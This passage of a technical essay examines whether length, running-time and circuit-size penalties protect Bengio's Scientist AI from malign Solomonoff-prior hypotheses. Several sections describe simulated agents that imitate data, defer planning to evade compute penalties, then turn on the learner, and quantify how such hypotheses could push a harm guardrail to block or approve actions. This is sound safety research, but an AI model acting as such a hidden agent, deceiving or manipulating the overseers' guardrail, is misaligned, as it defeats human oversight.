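The length penalty works against an agent only if the agent is an addition to a theory that was already correct. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes agents that evolve inside a simple world and come up with their plan themselves, so the theory contains no agentic instructions to count or delete.

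Xu estimates the length of such a theory, using Conway's Game of Life as the world. The rules take about six bytes in the most favourable language, a starting pattern that fits in an eight-by-eight box takes eight, and a rule for reading out the state of one cell at long intervals takes two. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. Most of this is guesswork, as Xu partly acknowledges. An eight-by-eight box allows 2⁶⁴ starting patterns, and nobody has shown that any of them leads to intelligent life. But if the estimate is roughly right, a world with agents in it takes fewer bits to specify than four of the extra parents in the earlier example.

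The theory also has to match the learner's data. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* relies on the agents to work out what those data are. Wei Dai's version of this step, quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, makes lengths easier to compare. Suppose two universes have the same laws but different starting conditions. One contains a planet where somebody is using the universal prior. In the other, a civilisation has built a trillion physical copies of that planet, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. A program needs the laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the right place, whether it specifies the real planet or one of the copies. The civilisation and its machines take no extra bits, because they follow from the laws and the starting conditions.

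If all these programs have about the same length, each copy gets about as much weight as the original. A trillion copies together weigh as much as one program that is 40 bits shorter, which far outweighs a ten-bit penalty. Wei Dai's version works only if the second universe's starting conditions are about as easy to specify as the first's and such civilisations are a common outcome. The post that quotes it adds that a complete theory must also specify when the interference happens. Picking one moment out of a million takes up to 20 bits. Some moments have shorter descriptions, but short descriptions are limited in number, so these moments become rarer as time goes on.

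### The Game of Life as a causal graph

All of this requires a format, such as ordinary code, in which a few hundred bits can start a very long computation. We can test whether a sparse causal graph can do this too by trying to write the Game of Life as one.

A cell in the game's grid is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive. In the causal graph, each cell has one statement per step, such as "cell (3, 7) is alive at step 12". Its parents are nine statements about step 11, one for the cell itself and one for each neighbour. Arrows only point forward in time, so the graph has no loops. The mechanism is a table with 2⁹ = 512 rows, and the cell is alive at step 12 in 140 of them.

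This graph is very sparse. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each statement depends on only nine of the million statements about the previous step. Every cell also uses the same mechanism, so the graph is close to ideal by the standards of the Scientist AI's prior.

It is also enough for any computation. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can carry signals, and collisions between them can act as logic gates. Paul Rendell built a Turing machine out of such patterns in 2000. If the grid has no edges and the game has no last step, every program, including the number-line planner, has a starting pattern that runs it.

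A stricter limit on parents does not help much. Matthew Cook proved that a one-dimensional system called Rule 110 is universal, even though each cell has only three parents and a table of eight rows. Two parents are also enough for universality, because one can split any larger table into operations on two values, with additional statements for the intermediate results. The Game of Life would then need a few dozen statements for each cell at each time step.

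If each true-or-false statement can have only one parent, it can only copy or reverse that parent, perhaps with some noise, so the graph cannot combine signals. Such a theory cannot express that the grass gets wet if it rains or if the sprinkler runs. A limit tight enough to prevent computation therefore also excludes nearly every theory in which two causes act together.

### Repeating a rule or writing out every node

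The length of the Game of Life theory depends on whether the format has a notation for repetition. Statisticians often draw a box, called a plate, around part of a graph to show that the part repeats a given number of times. With such notation, a theory needs only one copy of the mechanism to cover every cell at every step.

Describing a million steps of the 1,000 by 1,000 grid, with opposite edges joined so that every cell has eight neighbours, takes about 670 bits, plus whatever the format needs to express "repeat". The mechanism takes 512 bits as a plain table, the relative positions of the nine parents about 36, the dimensions of the grid and the number of steps about 40, the eight-by-eight starting pattern 64, and the choice of a cell to read out 20.

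Without repetition, the theory must have a separate entry for each cell at each step, which makes 10¹² entries.

| How the graph is written | Length in bits | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once and repeated | about 670 | 2^(−670) |
| One entry per node, one bit each | 10¹² | 2^(−10¹²) |
| One entry per node, with each parent named | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2^(−3.6 × 10¹⁴) |

In the last row, identifying each parent among 10¹² nodes takes 40 bits, so the theory would fill 45 terabytes. The middle row gives the smallest possible size for any format with a separate entry for each node.

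These written-out graphs are still in the hypothesis class, because the class has no length limit, but they never gain noticeable weight. Suppose the data are N yes-or-no observations. The theory that every observation is a fair coin toss takes only a few bits to write, and no theory can predict better than it by more than one bit per observation. A theory of 10¹² bits therefore has less weight than the coin-toss theory until the learner has seen about a trillion observations, however well it predicts. The repeated version can overtake the coin-toss theory after about 700 observations.

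Both graphs have the same nodes and arrows, with nine parents per node, so they are equally sparse, but their prior weights differ enormously. The protection therefore comes from banning repetition, not from sparsity. When repetition is allowed, a theory needs fewer bits per step the more steps it repeats. Ten more bits in the number of steps make the game run 1,024 times as long, and they lengthen the theory by as much as the ten bits of agentic instructions do.

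Bengio and colleagues' format almost has to let one mechanism serve many nodes, though they do not say so explicitly. A statement in ordinary language can begin with "every", as in "every mass attracts every other mass", and that is a repeat rule. Their examples also depend on such rules. They describe the world model for Go as one page of code with nine rules, which apply at every point on the board and every move. They also point out that the laws of physics take very few bits to state, which is true only because each law covers all places and times.

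If repetition is allowed and nothing limits a theory's size, sparse causal graphs can express any computation. A length-based prior on them then behaves like one on a general-purpose language, except for the added length of an interpreter written as a repeating graph. Honest theories that need a lot of computation have this added length too.

Banning repetition would reduce the weight of a simulated civilisation to practically nothing. Small planners would keep more weight, since a planner that looks only a few moves ahead takes far fewer nodes to write out. But we would also lose most of science. If a theory of gravity needs a separate mechanism for each falling apple, observing one apple doesn't help predict the next. The theory is also as long as the list of apples, so the prior no longer favours it over a bare record of what happened. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to learn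 from less data than today's models because the laws behind the data are short, but without repetition those laws would be as long as the data.

### Theories written as equations

Physicists often write theories as differential equations, which describe how quantities change from moment to moment. Restricting theories to such equations does not exclude arbitrary programs, even though the equations contain no code or grid of cells. Systems of ordinary differential equations built only from sums and products of their variables can simulate a Turing machine. In 2021, Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a flow of an ideal fluid that can do it too. The fluid has no friction, its flow pattern never changes, and it fills a three-dimensional sphere whose geometry they chose for the purpose. The starting position of a particle encodes a program and its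 input, and the particle eventually enters a certain region if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can therefore predict, for every starting position, whether the particle gets there. The construction needs extreme precision because the digits of the position hold the machine's memory. A memory of 1,000 bits takes about 300 decimal digits, and the slightest disturbance would erase most of it. Nothing suggests that real water behaves this way, but a theory is a mathematical object, so it can specify a starting position to as many digits as the length penalty allows.

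### What the inference budget can prevent

The second penalty, on planning that uses up inference, works much better against simulated civilisations than the length penalty. The prior gives a 670-bit theory plenty of weight, but the inference machine still has to work out what the theory predicts. For the small grid above, this means updating 10¹² cells, which a computer can do. A grid large enough for life to evolve, build computers and study other universes would presumably need vastly more. The network could not calculate which data such a theory makes likely, so it would underestimate its likelihood and drop it. The network's limits therefore act as an informal penalty on running time, which Solomonoff's ideal learner lacks.

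This protection is weaker when the agents take little compute to simulate, or when predicting the data requires them anyway. Go is again an example. Its rules are short, but no computer can play it optimally, and Bengio and colleagues note that strong approximate play takes a comparatively large network. The theory that both players follow these rules and are trying to win is short and, for games between experts, roughly correct. To use it, the inference machine must find good moves. A planner that is needed to predict the data therefore avoids the second penalty, because its planning improves the predictions.

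A malign agent could also put off most of its planning. Until it interferes, it only has to predict well and occasionally check whether the moment has come. That check might take very little computation. Bengio and colleagues have in mind a network that works on a complex takeover plan while also trying to explain the data, and such a network would predict less well. It is harder to see how the penalty would catch an agent that starts planning only when someone asks an important question. It would then have only one query's worth of computation for its plan, which may or may not be enough.

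Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their network can miss good theories altogether. They compare the search to mapping all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where you can't be sure of finding every peak unless you visit every spot. Missing a malign theory is helpful, but if the search misses the best honest theory, any malign theory it does find competes with a worse honest one and can easily gain an advantage of a thousandth of a bit per observation. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system every scientific theory that people have already proposed.

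### Criticism of the proposal

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises a related result by Bengio and colleagues, who use a Bayesian posterior to bound the probability that an action does harm. The paper grants that they openly state the condition for this bound, which is that the learner's world model must be adequate, but objects that checking this condition is about as hard as the original safety problem. The same objection applies to the length penalty, which protects the learner only when a good honest theory is among the candidates. In the coin example, M overtakes H because H is wrong about the coin. If the class also contains a short honest theory with the right bias, M has no advantage left and its extra bits count against it permanently.

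*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether the system could learn causal graphs. Without causal assumptions or the ability to act, a learner cannot deduce the right causal model from any amount of data. Suppose two events, A and B, each happen half the time and agree in 80 percent of cases. A theory in which A causes B and one in which B causes A both fit these data perfectly. The two theories have the same length and give every observation the same probability, so neither ever becomes more probable than the other. An experiment would distinguish them, since forcing A to happen affects B only if A is a cause of B.

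A Bayesian learner can still keep both graphs and average their answers, but some of its causal questions will stay open. A commenter replies that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answers that a system which relies on such descriptions indexes existing knowledge and does not do science. That seems too strong, because the scientific literature also contains the results of many experiments. The author also suggests that it may be impossible to build a formal language with a dependable connection to reality, and this objection is harder to answer. Stating theories in ordinary language avoids the problem, but it makes a theory's length in bits much less well defined. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the choice of language an important question.

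LawZero's newer work focuses on a different danger, that a predictor might acquire goals during training. Fornasiere and colleagues use the term consequence invariance for training that receives no information about whether a prediction led to good or bad results in the world, and so cannot reward predictions for their effects. They add that one ingredient, accurately evaluating certain hypothetical questions, remains an open problem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The paper itself, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), also considers whether an agent could emerge inside the network by accident, and whether training could produce dangerous, still inaccurate predictors before it produces an honest one.

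A malign hypothesis can influence a network's predictions without any of these accidents. If such hypotheses hold five percent of the posterior, consequence-invariant training that makes the network match the posterior perfectly would give them five percent of the influence on its predictions.

How much damage malign hypotheses can do with a given share of the posterior depends on how the predictions are used. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail that rejects an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is one percent and the honest theories put the risk of some action at two percent. Malign hypotheses with five percent of the posterior can lower the estimate only to 1.9 percent, by assigning the action zero risk, and the guardrail still rejects it. They would need at least half of the posterior to get the action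 approved. Blocking a safe action takes a much smaller share. If the honest estimate is 0.1 percent, malign hypotheses with just over 0.9 percent of the posterior can push the total above the threshold by predicting certain harm.

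## A cap on program length

A length penalty only makes long theories less likely. A designer could go further and set a maximum length of N bits, rejecting every longer program. The class would then be finite, with fewer than 2^(N+1) programs. For the cap to exclude agents and still keep the theories the learner needs, N has to satisfy

length of the longest needed theory ≤ N < length of the shortest agent-simulating program

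For a very modest learner, such an N may exist. In WebPPL, the theory that a coin has an unknown bias takes 56 characters:

```
var b=uniform(0,1);repeat(11,function(){return flip(b)})
```

The number-line planner took 264, so a cap of 100 characters keeps the coin and rejects that planner. But shorter planners exist, and this one takes 76 characters:

```
sample(Infer({model(){var a=uniformDraw([-1,0,1]);factor(100*a);return a}}))
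```

This program scores a step left, a step right and staying put by the position each leads to, and almost always steps right. It looks only one move ahead, but it counts as agent-simulating because it chooses an action by its result. The cap now has to fall between 56 and 75 characters, which leaves room for little more than the coin.

That program is not a concern, so a designer might settle for an N below the length of the shortest malign hypothesis. That length is much harder to find. Writing a malign program gives only an upper bound on it, while a safe cap needs a proof that no shorter program is malign. Checking every shorter program is impractical because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ programs of 128 bits, and no algorithm can decide in general what a program will do.

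### Known and guessed sizes

Xu estimated that a Game of Life world with agents in it takes 128 bits to specify. Half of those bits are for the starting pattern, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives only weak evidence that 64 bits are enough. The smallest pattern that grows forever has 10 live cells, and a pattern of 12 cells copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Xu concludes that an eight-by-eight box could hold a pattern that leads to intelligent life, but admits to not being an expert. Growing and copying fall far short of intelligence, so the upper end of Xu's range, 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), seems no less plausible than 128 bits.

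The sizes of universal interpreters are much more certain, because people have written such interpreters. John Tromp invented binary lambda calculus in 2004, and his paper *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes it as a simple, concrete way to define the length of an object's shortest description. Every program in this language is a function, written as a string of bits. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits, according to a page of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. A programmer who publishes as justine (2022) gives 21.25 bytes, or 170 bits, though the two figures may follow slightly different conventions.

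Useful theories vary in length far more. In Stan, a language that statisticians use, the coin theory takes 84 characters without the line breaks:

```
data{int N;array[N] int y;}
parameters{real<lower=0,upper=1>b;}
model{y~bernoulli(b);}
```

At the other extreme, Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guesses that a very inefficient C program simulating the universe under all known physics might take ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. The equations and their twenty or so constants fill about a page, and the definitions of the symbols and the underlying mathematics fill two more. Hutter conjectures that the shortest version on a universal machine could be a tenth as long.

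| Program | Length in bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life world with agents | 128 (80 to 8,000) | guess |
| Interpreter for binary lambda calculus, in itself | 232 | existing program |
| Coin theory in WebPPL | 448 | character count |
| One-move planner in WebPPL | 608 | character count |
| Coin theory in Stan | 672 | character count |
| Number-line planner in WebPPL | 2,112 | character count |
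| Interpreter for binary lambda calculus, in C | 5,200 | existing program |
| Known physics, shortest version | 16,000 | guess |
| Known physics in C | 160,000 | guess |

The lengths in the table are only roughly comparable because the programs are in different languages. If they were directly comparable, they would rule out any cap that keeps physics and excludes agents, since even the Stan coin theory is longer than Xu's whole universe. The IOCCC page gives 650 bytes for Tromp's binary lambda calculus interpreter in C and 29 for the same interpreter in binary lambda calculus, a ratio of about 22 to 1. The C version has to spell out operations that binary lambda calculus has built in. Stan has a single word for a biased coin, but binary lambda calculus would first need code for fractions and random draws.

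The length of the shortest program for a task differs between two languages by at most the length of an interpreter. But an interpreter for Stan would be far longer than any program in the upper half of the table, so the bound doesn't determine which of those programs would be shorter in a common language. The only safe comparisons are within one language, such as between the 56-character WebPPL coin theory and the 76-character one-move planner.

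### One short program that runs all the others

A program slightly longer than an interpreter can run every possible program by counting through all strings of bits and interpreting each one. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on. This schedule, called dovetailing, prevents a program that never halts from blocking the ones after it, so every program can eventually run for any given number of steps.

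Hutter uses this method to define a multiverse that contains every computable universe. Each universe is a row of an infinite table, and a single program prints the table by zigzagging along its diagonals. In binary lambda calculus, this program might take a few hundred bits, most of them for the interpreter. A cap that allows this program also allows a simulation of every agent that any program can describe, even an agent whose program is a billion bits long.

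On its own, though, this program predicts nothing about the learner's data, because it doesn't specify which row to read. A row's number takes about as many bits as the program that generates the row. Hutter illustrates the problem with the string 110111001011…, which lists the binary numbers in order. A tiny program prints this string, and if a finite string of bits can describe our universe, the string contains that description somewhere. But specifying where takes as many bits as the description itself. If the dovetailing code takes c bits, a cap of N leaves only N − c bits to pick a row, which is too few for the row number of a program longer than the cap. Such a program's row can still be picked if it has some property with a short description, such as being the first to contain a certain pattern.

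Random choices open a much wider gap. A short probabilistic program can toss coins, treat the results as the text of another program, and run it. A universal machine fed with coin tosses produces the Solomonoff prior, so the predictions of this one short program are those of the Solomonoff prior over programs of every length. If it takes c bits and the cap N is at least c, the capped mixture C_N satisfies

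C_N(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M(x)

for every string x, where M is the Solomonoff prior without any cap. Suppose the cap is 1,000 bits and c is 300. A malign program of 5,000 bits is no longer a separate theory, but it keeps a weight of 2^(−5,300) inside the coin-tossing program. Compared with theories under the cap, it has lost 300 bits, and it can make those up with enough data.

The Stan coin theory uses a harmless version of the same trick. Its code draws the coin's bias at random instead of specifying it, and inference then finds the values that fit the data. In the same way, a few lines of Stan can describe a model with a thousand unknown numbers. Statisticians can tolerate a length cap largely because what a model learns doesn't count towards its length. In a universal language, however, a model can also learn a program, and that program's length doesn't count either.

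A designer could close the gap by counting coin tosses towards the cap. But the theory that the data are fair coin tosses uses one toss per observation, so the cap would exclude it after N observations. A better rule would count only tosses that don't go straight into the output. The fair-coin theory would then stay within the cap, and a theory of a coin with an unknown bias would use one bit of the cap for each digit of the bias it draws. Models with thousands of unknown numbers would use many bits.

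### Specifying where the data come from

Even under the stricter rule, a short program can generate a whole universe. To predict a learner's observations, it must also specify where in that universe to find them. Hutter therefore compares theories by the total length of their descriptions of the starting conditions, the laws and the observer's location.

The last of these can be surprisingly small. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so if the program sorts them by when they formed, the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes another 3 bits, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. This total leaves out the code that recognises a star, a planet or a person in the simulation. Coordinates don't need that code, and specifying them to the nearest metre and second takes about 330 bits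 for the observable universe. Either way, the program needs a rule that turns the state of a camera or a nerve at that spot into a string of bits. Xu expects the rule for picking out a person's typing to be very complicated.

Agents in another universe also have a pointer problem. The simplest rule for reading the Game of Life, for example, might sample one cell from the first step onwards, long before any life exists to control it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives Christiano's reply that the simplest ways of reading our universe don't produce a person's typing either, so the honest program also needs a complicated rule. A late starting time need not make the program much longer, since "Start at step 2^(2^100)" is a short instruction, and agents who arise earlier can wait until then to influence the output.

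Wei Dai's comparison of the two programs, quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, makes the sums explicit. Dai uses the name Predictoria for the universe with the real planet and Adversaria for the one whose civilisation builds the copies. If K stands for the length of the shortest program, the totals are

honest: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start, given the laws) + K(pointer to the planet)

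malign: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start, given the laws) + K(pointer to one copy)

The two universes share their laws, so the laws add the same length to both programs. If the two initial conditions are also about equally long, and so are the two pointers, as Dai assumes, a cap cannot separate the programs. Suppose each program is roughly 16,000 bits long, as in Hutter's guess, and the malign one needs 20 more bits to specify when to interfere. To exclude only the malign program, the designer would have to know the honest program's length to within 20 bits.

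Most of the obstacles that Wyeth's post lists for Adversaria would add bits to the malign total. If only one suitable universe in a thousand produces a civilisation that wants to influence others, specifying such a universe takes about ten bits. The intelligence also has to evolve, because if the program had to contain a definition of intelligence, an honest program could use the same definition to specify the predictor directly, and would be shorter because it wouldn't also have to simulate Adversaria. If Predictoria is complicated, the agents must run far more simulations to include it. They may also have to coordinate with rival civilisations that have the same idea.

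### Attempts to put numbers on the terms

Neither Dai nor Wyeth gives a length for any of these terms. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a reply to Christiano, offers guesses. It also gives a range for each guess, with a 50 percent chance of containing the figure its author would reach after another hour's thought.

| What the malign program has to pay for | Guess in bits | Range |
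|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate data that matter to decision makers elsewhere | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later turn on the learner | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total | 96 | |
| Competing program without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

The competing program in the last row searches possible worlds for data that important decisions depend on, and prints those data. Like the agents, it focuses on decision makers, but it never deceives anyone. Both routes must still pick out our data from all the data that matter to some decision maker, which adds the same number of bits to each. On these guesses the honest route is 66 bits shorter, which would give malign hypotheses a share of about one in 10²⁰. A cap on length set within that gap could also exclude the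 malign programs while keeping the honest one, but no one knows where to set it.

The largest item, 40 bits, reflects a disagreement about what the agents can know. They live in the program's working memory and never see its output. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally likely one prints a 0. According to the response, the agents therefore have almost no basis for choosing what to write or where. Christiano answers that this uncertainty also applies to the honest program, so it cancels in the comparison. A camera's data might sit in the magnetisation of a hard drive that nobody designed to be easy to read from outside the universe, but the agents could write in giant clumps of matter or in the highest-energy events their physics allows, and try many such channels at once.

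Christiano also proposes a shorter malign program that searches many worlds for a pattern that agents would build in order to be found. It would replace the first three rows of the table and most of the fourth. The author tentatively thinks that the bits needed to specify a search for such messages and a search for important data are within 8 to 15 of each other, which would eliminate most of the 66-bit gap. Christiano thinks searching for messages is clearly simpler. He is also surprised by the table's 15 and 5 bits, which imply that only one civilisation in a million would try. If a civilisation decided at random whether to try, with a one percent chance of trying, that would add only seven bits to its program.

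Hutter's 111 bits come from a count of stars and people, but all the other figures in this dispute are personal guesses. The starting conditions may be the least certain term. Dai's argument requires Adversaria's starting conditions to be about as short as Predictoria's, and there is no way to check that from the comparison.

### The programs that a cap removes

A length cap can exclude agents that have to be written out in full. A million-bit program might spell out an agent's goals, its plans and a detailed model of the learner. Its prior weight would be only 2^(−1,000,000), but without a cap, a few million observations could make it the leading hypothesis if no shorter program fitted the data as well. A cap of 20,000 bits that also counts the hidden coin tosses would exclude it however much data arrived.

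The cap also reduces the freedom that Xu attributes to simulated civilisations. Xu argues that a learner has seen at least a megabyte of data by the time it faces an important decision, so the programs that reproduce those data exactly are about a million bytes long. A universe with agents takes up perhaps 1,000 of those bytes, and the rest can specify one whose inhabitants care about this particular decision. Under a cap of 20,000 bits (2,500 bytes), almost no record of that size has a program that reproduces it exactly, so the surviving theories must treat most of the details as random.

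The cap also limits how much detail legitimate theories can contain. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so a biological theory that includes it as fixed text needs about six billion bits. Dictionaries, street maps and tables of measured constants also add to a program's length, though by less. The learner could still receive such facts as data, but it couldn't build them into a theory.

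A program can produce a civilisation from a few hundred bits of rules and a small starting pattern, so it fits well under any length cap that allows programs that model physics. It has to run for an enormous time, however, so a limit on running time might exclude it. A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers to cap both, because a finite, computable learner is easier to reason about.

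## A limit on running time

A designer can count a program's running time against it, either by giving slow programs less weight or by rejecting every program that exceeds a time limit. The Scientist AI's limited inference machine would do something like this informally. How much this restriction helps depends on how heavily each step of computation is penalized relative to each bit of program length.

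### Charging for the logarithm of the time

In 1984 Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity, Kt, that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If program p takes t(p, x) steps to print the string x, then

Kt(x) = min over p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)]

so doubling the running time costs as much as one more bit of code. This exchange rate matches the time it takes to find a program by blind search. As *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) explains, a universal search needs about 2^ℓ · t steps to find a solution that is ℓ bits long and runs for t steps. The logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t.

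Logarithms grow very slowly. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. The penalty for a simulation with that many steps is log₂ 10¹²⁰, or about 399 bits.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn Kt into a prior by dividing each program's usual weight by its running time:

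S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

where the sum runs over the programs that print x. They compare it with the speed prior that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. In the usual picture of the Solomonoff prior, a monkey types a program at random. For Schmidhuber's prior, according to *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), the monkey must first type a time limit, and a program that overruns it prints nothing. Filan and colleagues show that this prior equals the sum above, up to a constant factor, with 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)). Each bit of length therefore counts twice, while time counts the same as before.

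The table gives the penalty in bits for three programs from earlier sections. The running times of the first and last are guesses, as is the length of the last. The final column counts one bit for each gate of a circuit that does the same computation.

| Program | Length | Steps | S_Kt | Schmidhuber's prior | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-line planner | 870 | 10⁶ | 890 | 1,760 | about 48,000 |
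| Small Game of Life grid | 670 | 10¹² | 710 | 1,380 | at least 10¹² |
| Game of Life world with agents | 128 | 10¹²⁰ | 527 | 655 | about 10¹²⁰ |

The lengths come from different languages, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the two priors that use a logarithm penalize a computation as large as the universe's history only as much as 50 extra characters of code.

Even those 399 bits may mostly cancel, because an honest theory that simulates our universe from its beginning is slow too. If the agents' universe takes a million times as many steps, the difference is only 20 bits. The running-time penalty matters more when a fast honest theory exists. If one predicts the data in 10¹⁵ steps, its penalty is 50 bits, which is 349 bits less than the penalty for the world with agents. But a fast theory needs approximations and shortcuts, which take code. If that code makes the fast theory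 more than 349 bits longer than the simulation, the simulation still has the higher prior.

Filan and colleagues prove that, under S_Kt, the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. This bound covers only strings of about t bits or more, because a program that contains a copy of a string can print it in about as many steps as the string has bits. The same calculation shows that, for any given data, all programs that take at least 10¹²⁰ steps have a combined prior weight of at most 10⁻¹²⁰. But an honest theory of 5,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁵, so the bound still allows the slow programs to far outweigh it.

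The penalty also does little to exclude an agent that puts off its planning. The formula counts all the steps a program has taken so far, so an agent that has used 10¹⁵ steps to predict the data can use another 10¹⁵ on a single crucial prediction and add one bit to its penalty.

### What the logarithmic charge does to accuracy

The learner gives up little accuracy for this modest protection. Let L_S be its expected loss over the first n observations, and L_μ the loss of a predictor that knows the true process μ. If a program can calculate μ's probabilities, at least up to a constant factor, in a time bounded by a fixed power of n, then Filan and colleagues prove that

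L_S − L_μ ≤ 2D + 2√(L_μ · D)

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. When the process is deterministic, L_μ is zero and the learner makes at most 2D mistakes. The logarithm comes from the division by running time. A law that takes n³ steps to compute costs 60 bits more than its length after a million observations and 90 bits more after a billion.

They prove a similar bound for Schmidhuber's prior on deterministic sequences but leave the random case open. These definitions include random choices in the program's code, so his prior, too, counts them twice.

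Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's. Schmidhuber's takes exponential time and S_Kt doubly exponential time, and neither is computable in polynomial time. The inhabitants of Wyeth's Adversaria cannot compute Solomonoff's prior, which is one obstacle to influencing it. They could in principle compute a speed prior, although a program simulating a civilisation that spent doubly exponential time on this would get less prior weight because it runs slowly.

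### Charging for every gate

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Each gate computes one bit from others only once, so a long computation generally needs a large circuit. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Evan Hubinger points out that the number of gates is already a kind of description length. A prior on circuit size therefore needs no separate simplicity term, unlike a prior on a Turing machine's running time.

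If each gate counts as one bit, a circuit of 10¹²⁰ gates has a weight of 2^(−10¹²⁰). The true number of bits would be higher, since naming the two inputs of each gate takes 40 bits in a circuit with a million gates. Like the written-out graphs discussed earlier, a simulated universe of this size could not outweigh the coin-toss theory until the learner had made about 10¹²⁰ observations.

The number-line planner fares much better. With four moves, it must score three possible moves for each of 16 combinations of position and moves left, which makes 48 expected scores. At a guess of 1,000 gates per score, this gives the 48,000 gates in the table. A planner that looks 40 moves ahead needs 4,800 scores and 4.8 million gates, if it stores and reuses each score. The rule "step towards 3" would still get more weight than the planner, since the rule might take only a few dozen gates.

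A penalty per gate also works against good theories. Hubinger gives the example of spheres bouncing around in a box, where during training most spheres collide only with their neighbours. With 1,000 spheres, a general theory checks 499,500 pairs for collisions at each moment. A theory that checks only six neighbours for each sphere needs 3,000 checks, but it fails once the spheres start to mix. It is about 166 times faster, which is worth 7.4 bits under a logarithmic penalty. That is less than one character of code, so the general theory would probably keep its lead. But under a per-gate penalty, with 1,000 gates per check, the neighbours-only circuit saves almost 500 million gates per simulated moment, and the general theory would lose until the data showed enough mixing.

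Quantum physics is the extreme case. The standard method for simulating 300 interacting particles with two states each tracks 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 10⁹⁰. A logarithmic penalty on running time adds only about 300 bits to the length of the equations, but no circuit of feasible size could solve them this way. Hubinger sees no evidence that a shortcut exists in nature, so he expects a simplicity prior to predict fundamental physics much better than a speed prior. He is less sure about larger things. Animals evolved to save energy, and fast computation saves energy, so a speed prior might suit theories about animals and people fairly well.

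A learner that penalises slow theories may also stop expecting to find them. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* examines the chance of finding a shorter description of data after a long time without progress. If the data come from Schmidhuber's speed prior, that chance is approximately zero. The paper calls this prior the most "conservative" of those it compares, because under it the best compression found so far is expected to be final. That expectation would be a drawback in a learner meant to discover laws nobody has thought of.

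### Cut-off induction

One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests a learner that gives equal weight to all programs of length N that run for at most T steps, and none to slower programs. Short theories still get more weight. If a theory takes K bits and the machine ignores whatever follows, then 2^(N−K) of the 2^N programs begin with that theory, so its share of the prior is at least 2^(−K).

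An error bound follows from this. Let C(x) be the probability that the learner gives to the data x, and let P be any predictor in the class that takes K bits. Then C(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · P(x), and therefore

log₂(1/C(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + K

The left side is the learner's total loss over all observations. It exceeds P's loss by at most K bits, however many observations there are. If K is 5,000, the excess averages at most 0.000005 bits per observation over a billion observations.

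The time limit is also easy to enforce, because a machine can stop any program after T steps. A program can't get around the limit by running an interpreter, because the interpreted program's steps count towards the interpreter's total. The coin-tossing program that got around the length cap has to generate its random code and run it within the same T steps. If T is 10³⁰, no theory in the class can run a simulation that takes 10¹²⁰ steps.

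But a time limit would probably exclude our own universe too. Another commenter objects that the surviving theories would then not be scientific hypotheses in the ordinary sense. The proposer replies that scientists rarely simulate fundamental physics and mostly look for better approximations. The objector answers that we judge a theory such as evolution by its own complexity, without adding the complexity of every approximation used to apply it. A program chosen for being short and fast might be right about the past for reasons unrelated to how the world works, and then we would have less reason to trust it in new situations.

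The two also disagree about whether the search would find another learning program, with a better prior of its own. The proposer thinks a general learner that ends up running a program would almost never be the shortest way to write that program. The objector replies that in a moderately complex world, a learner can be shorter than a description of the world. Either can be right, depending on the learner's prior. Suppose a direct description takes 5,000 bits and the inner learner takes 500. The inner learner doesn't start with a description of the world, so it also loses bits while it learns. If its prior gives the right description a weight of 2^(−5,000), its total can reach 5,500 bits and the direct description wins. If its prior suits the world better and gives a weight of 2^(−4,000), its total is at most 4,500 bits, and the inner learner, which could be an agent, ends up at least 2⁵⁰⁰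 times as probable as the direct description.

The error bound covers only predictors that finish within the limit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a broader result for an idealised Solomonoff learner that no computer could run. Any predictor's advantage over this learner is at most the information about the data that the predictor contained from the start. A time-limited learner has no such guarantee against slow predictors, so a theory that needs more than T steps might forever predict each observation slightly better than the learner does.

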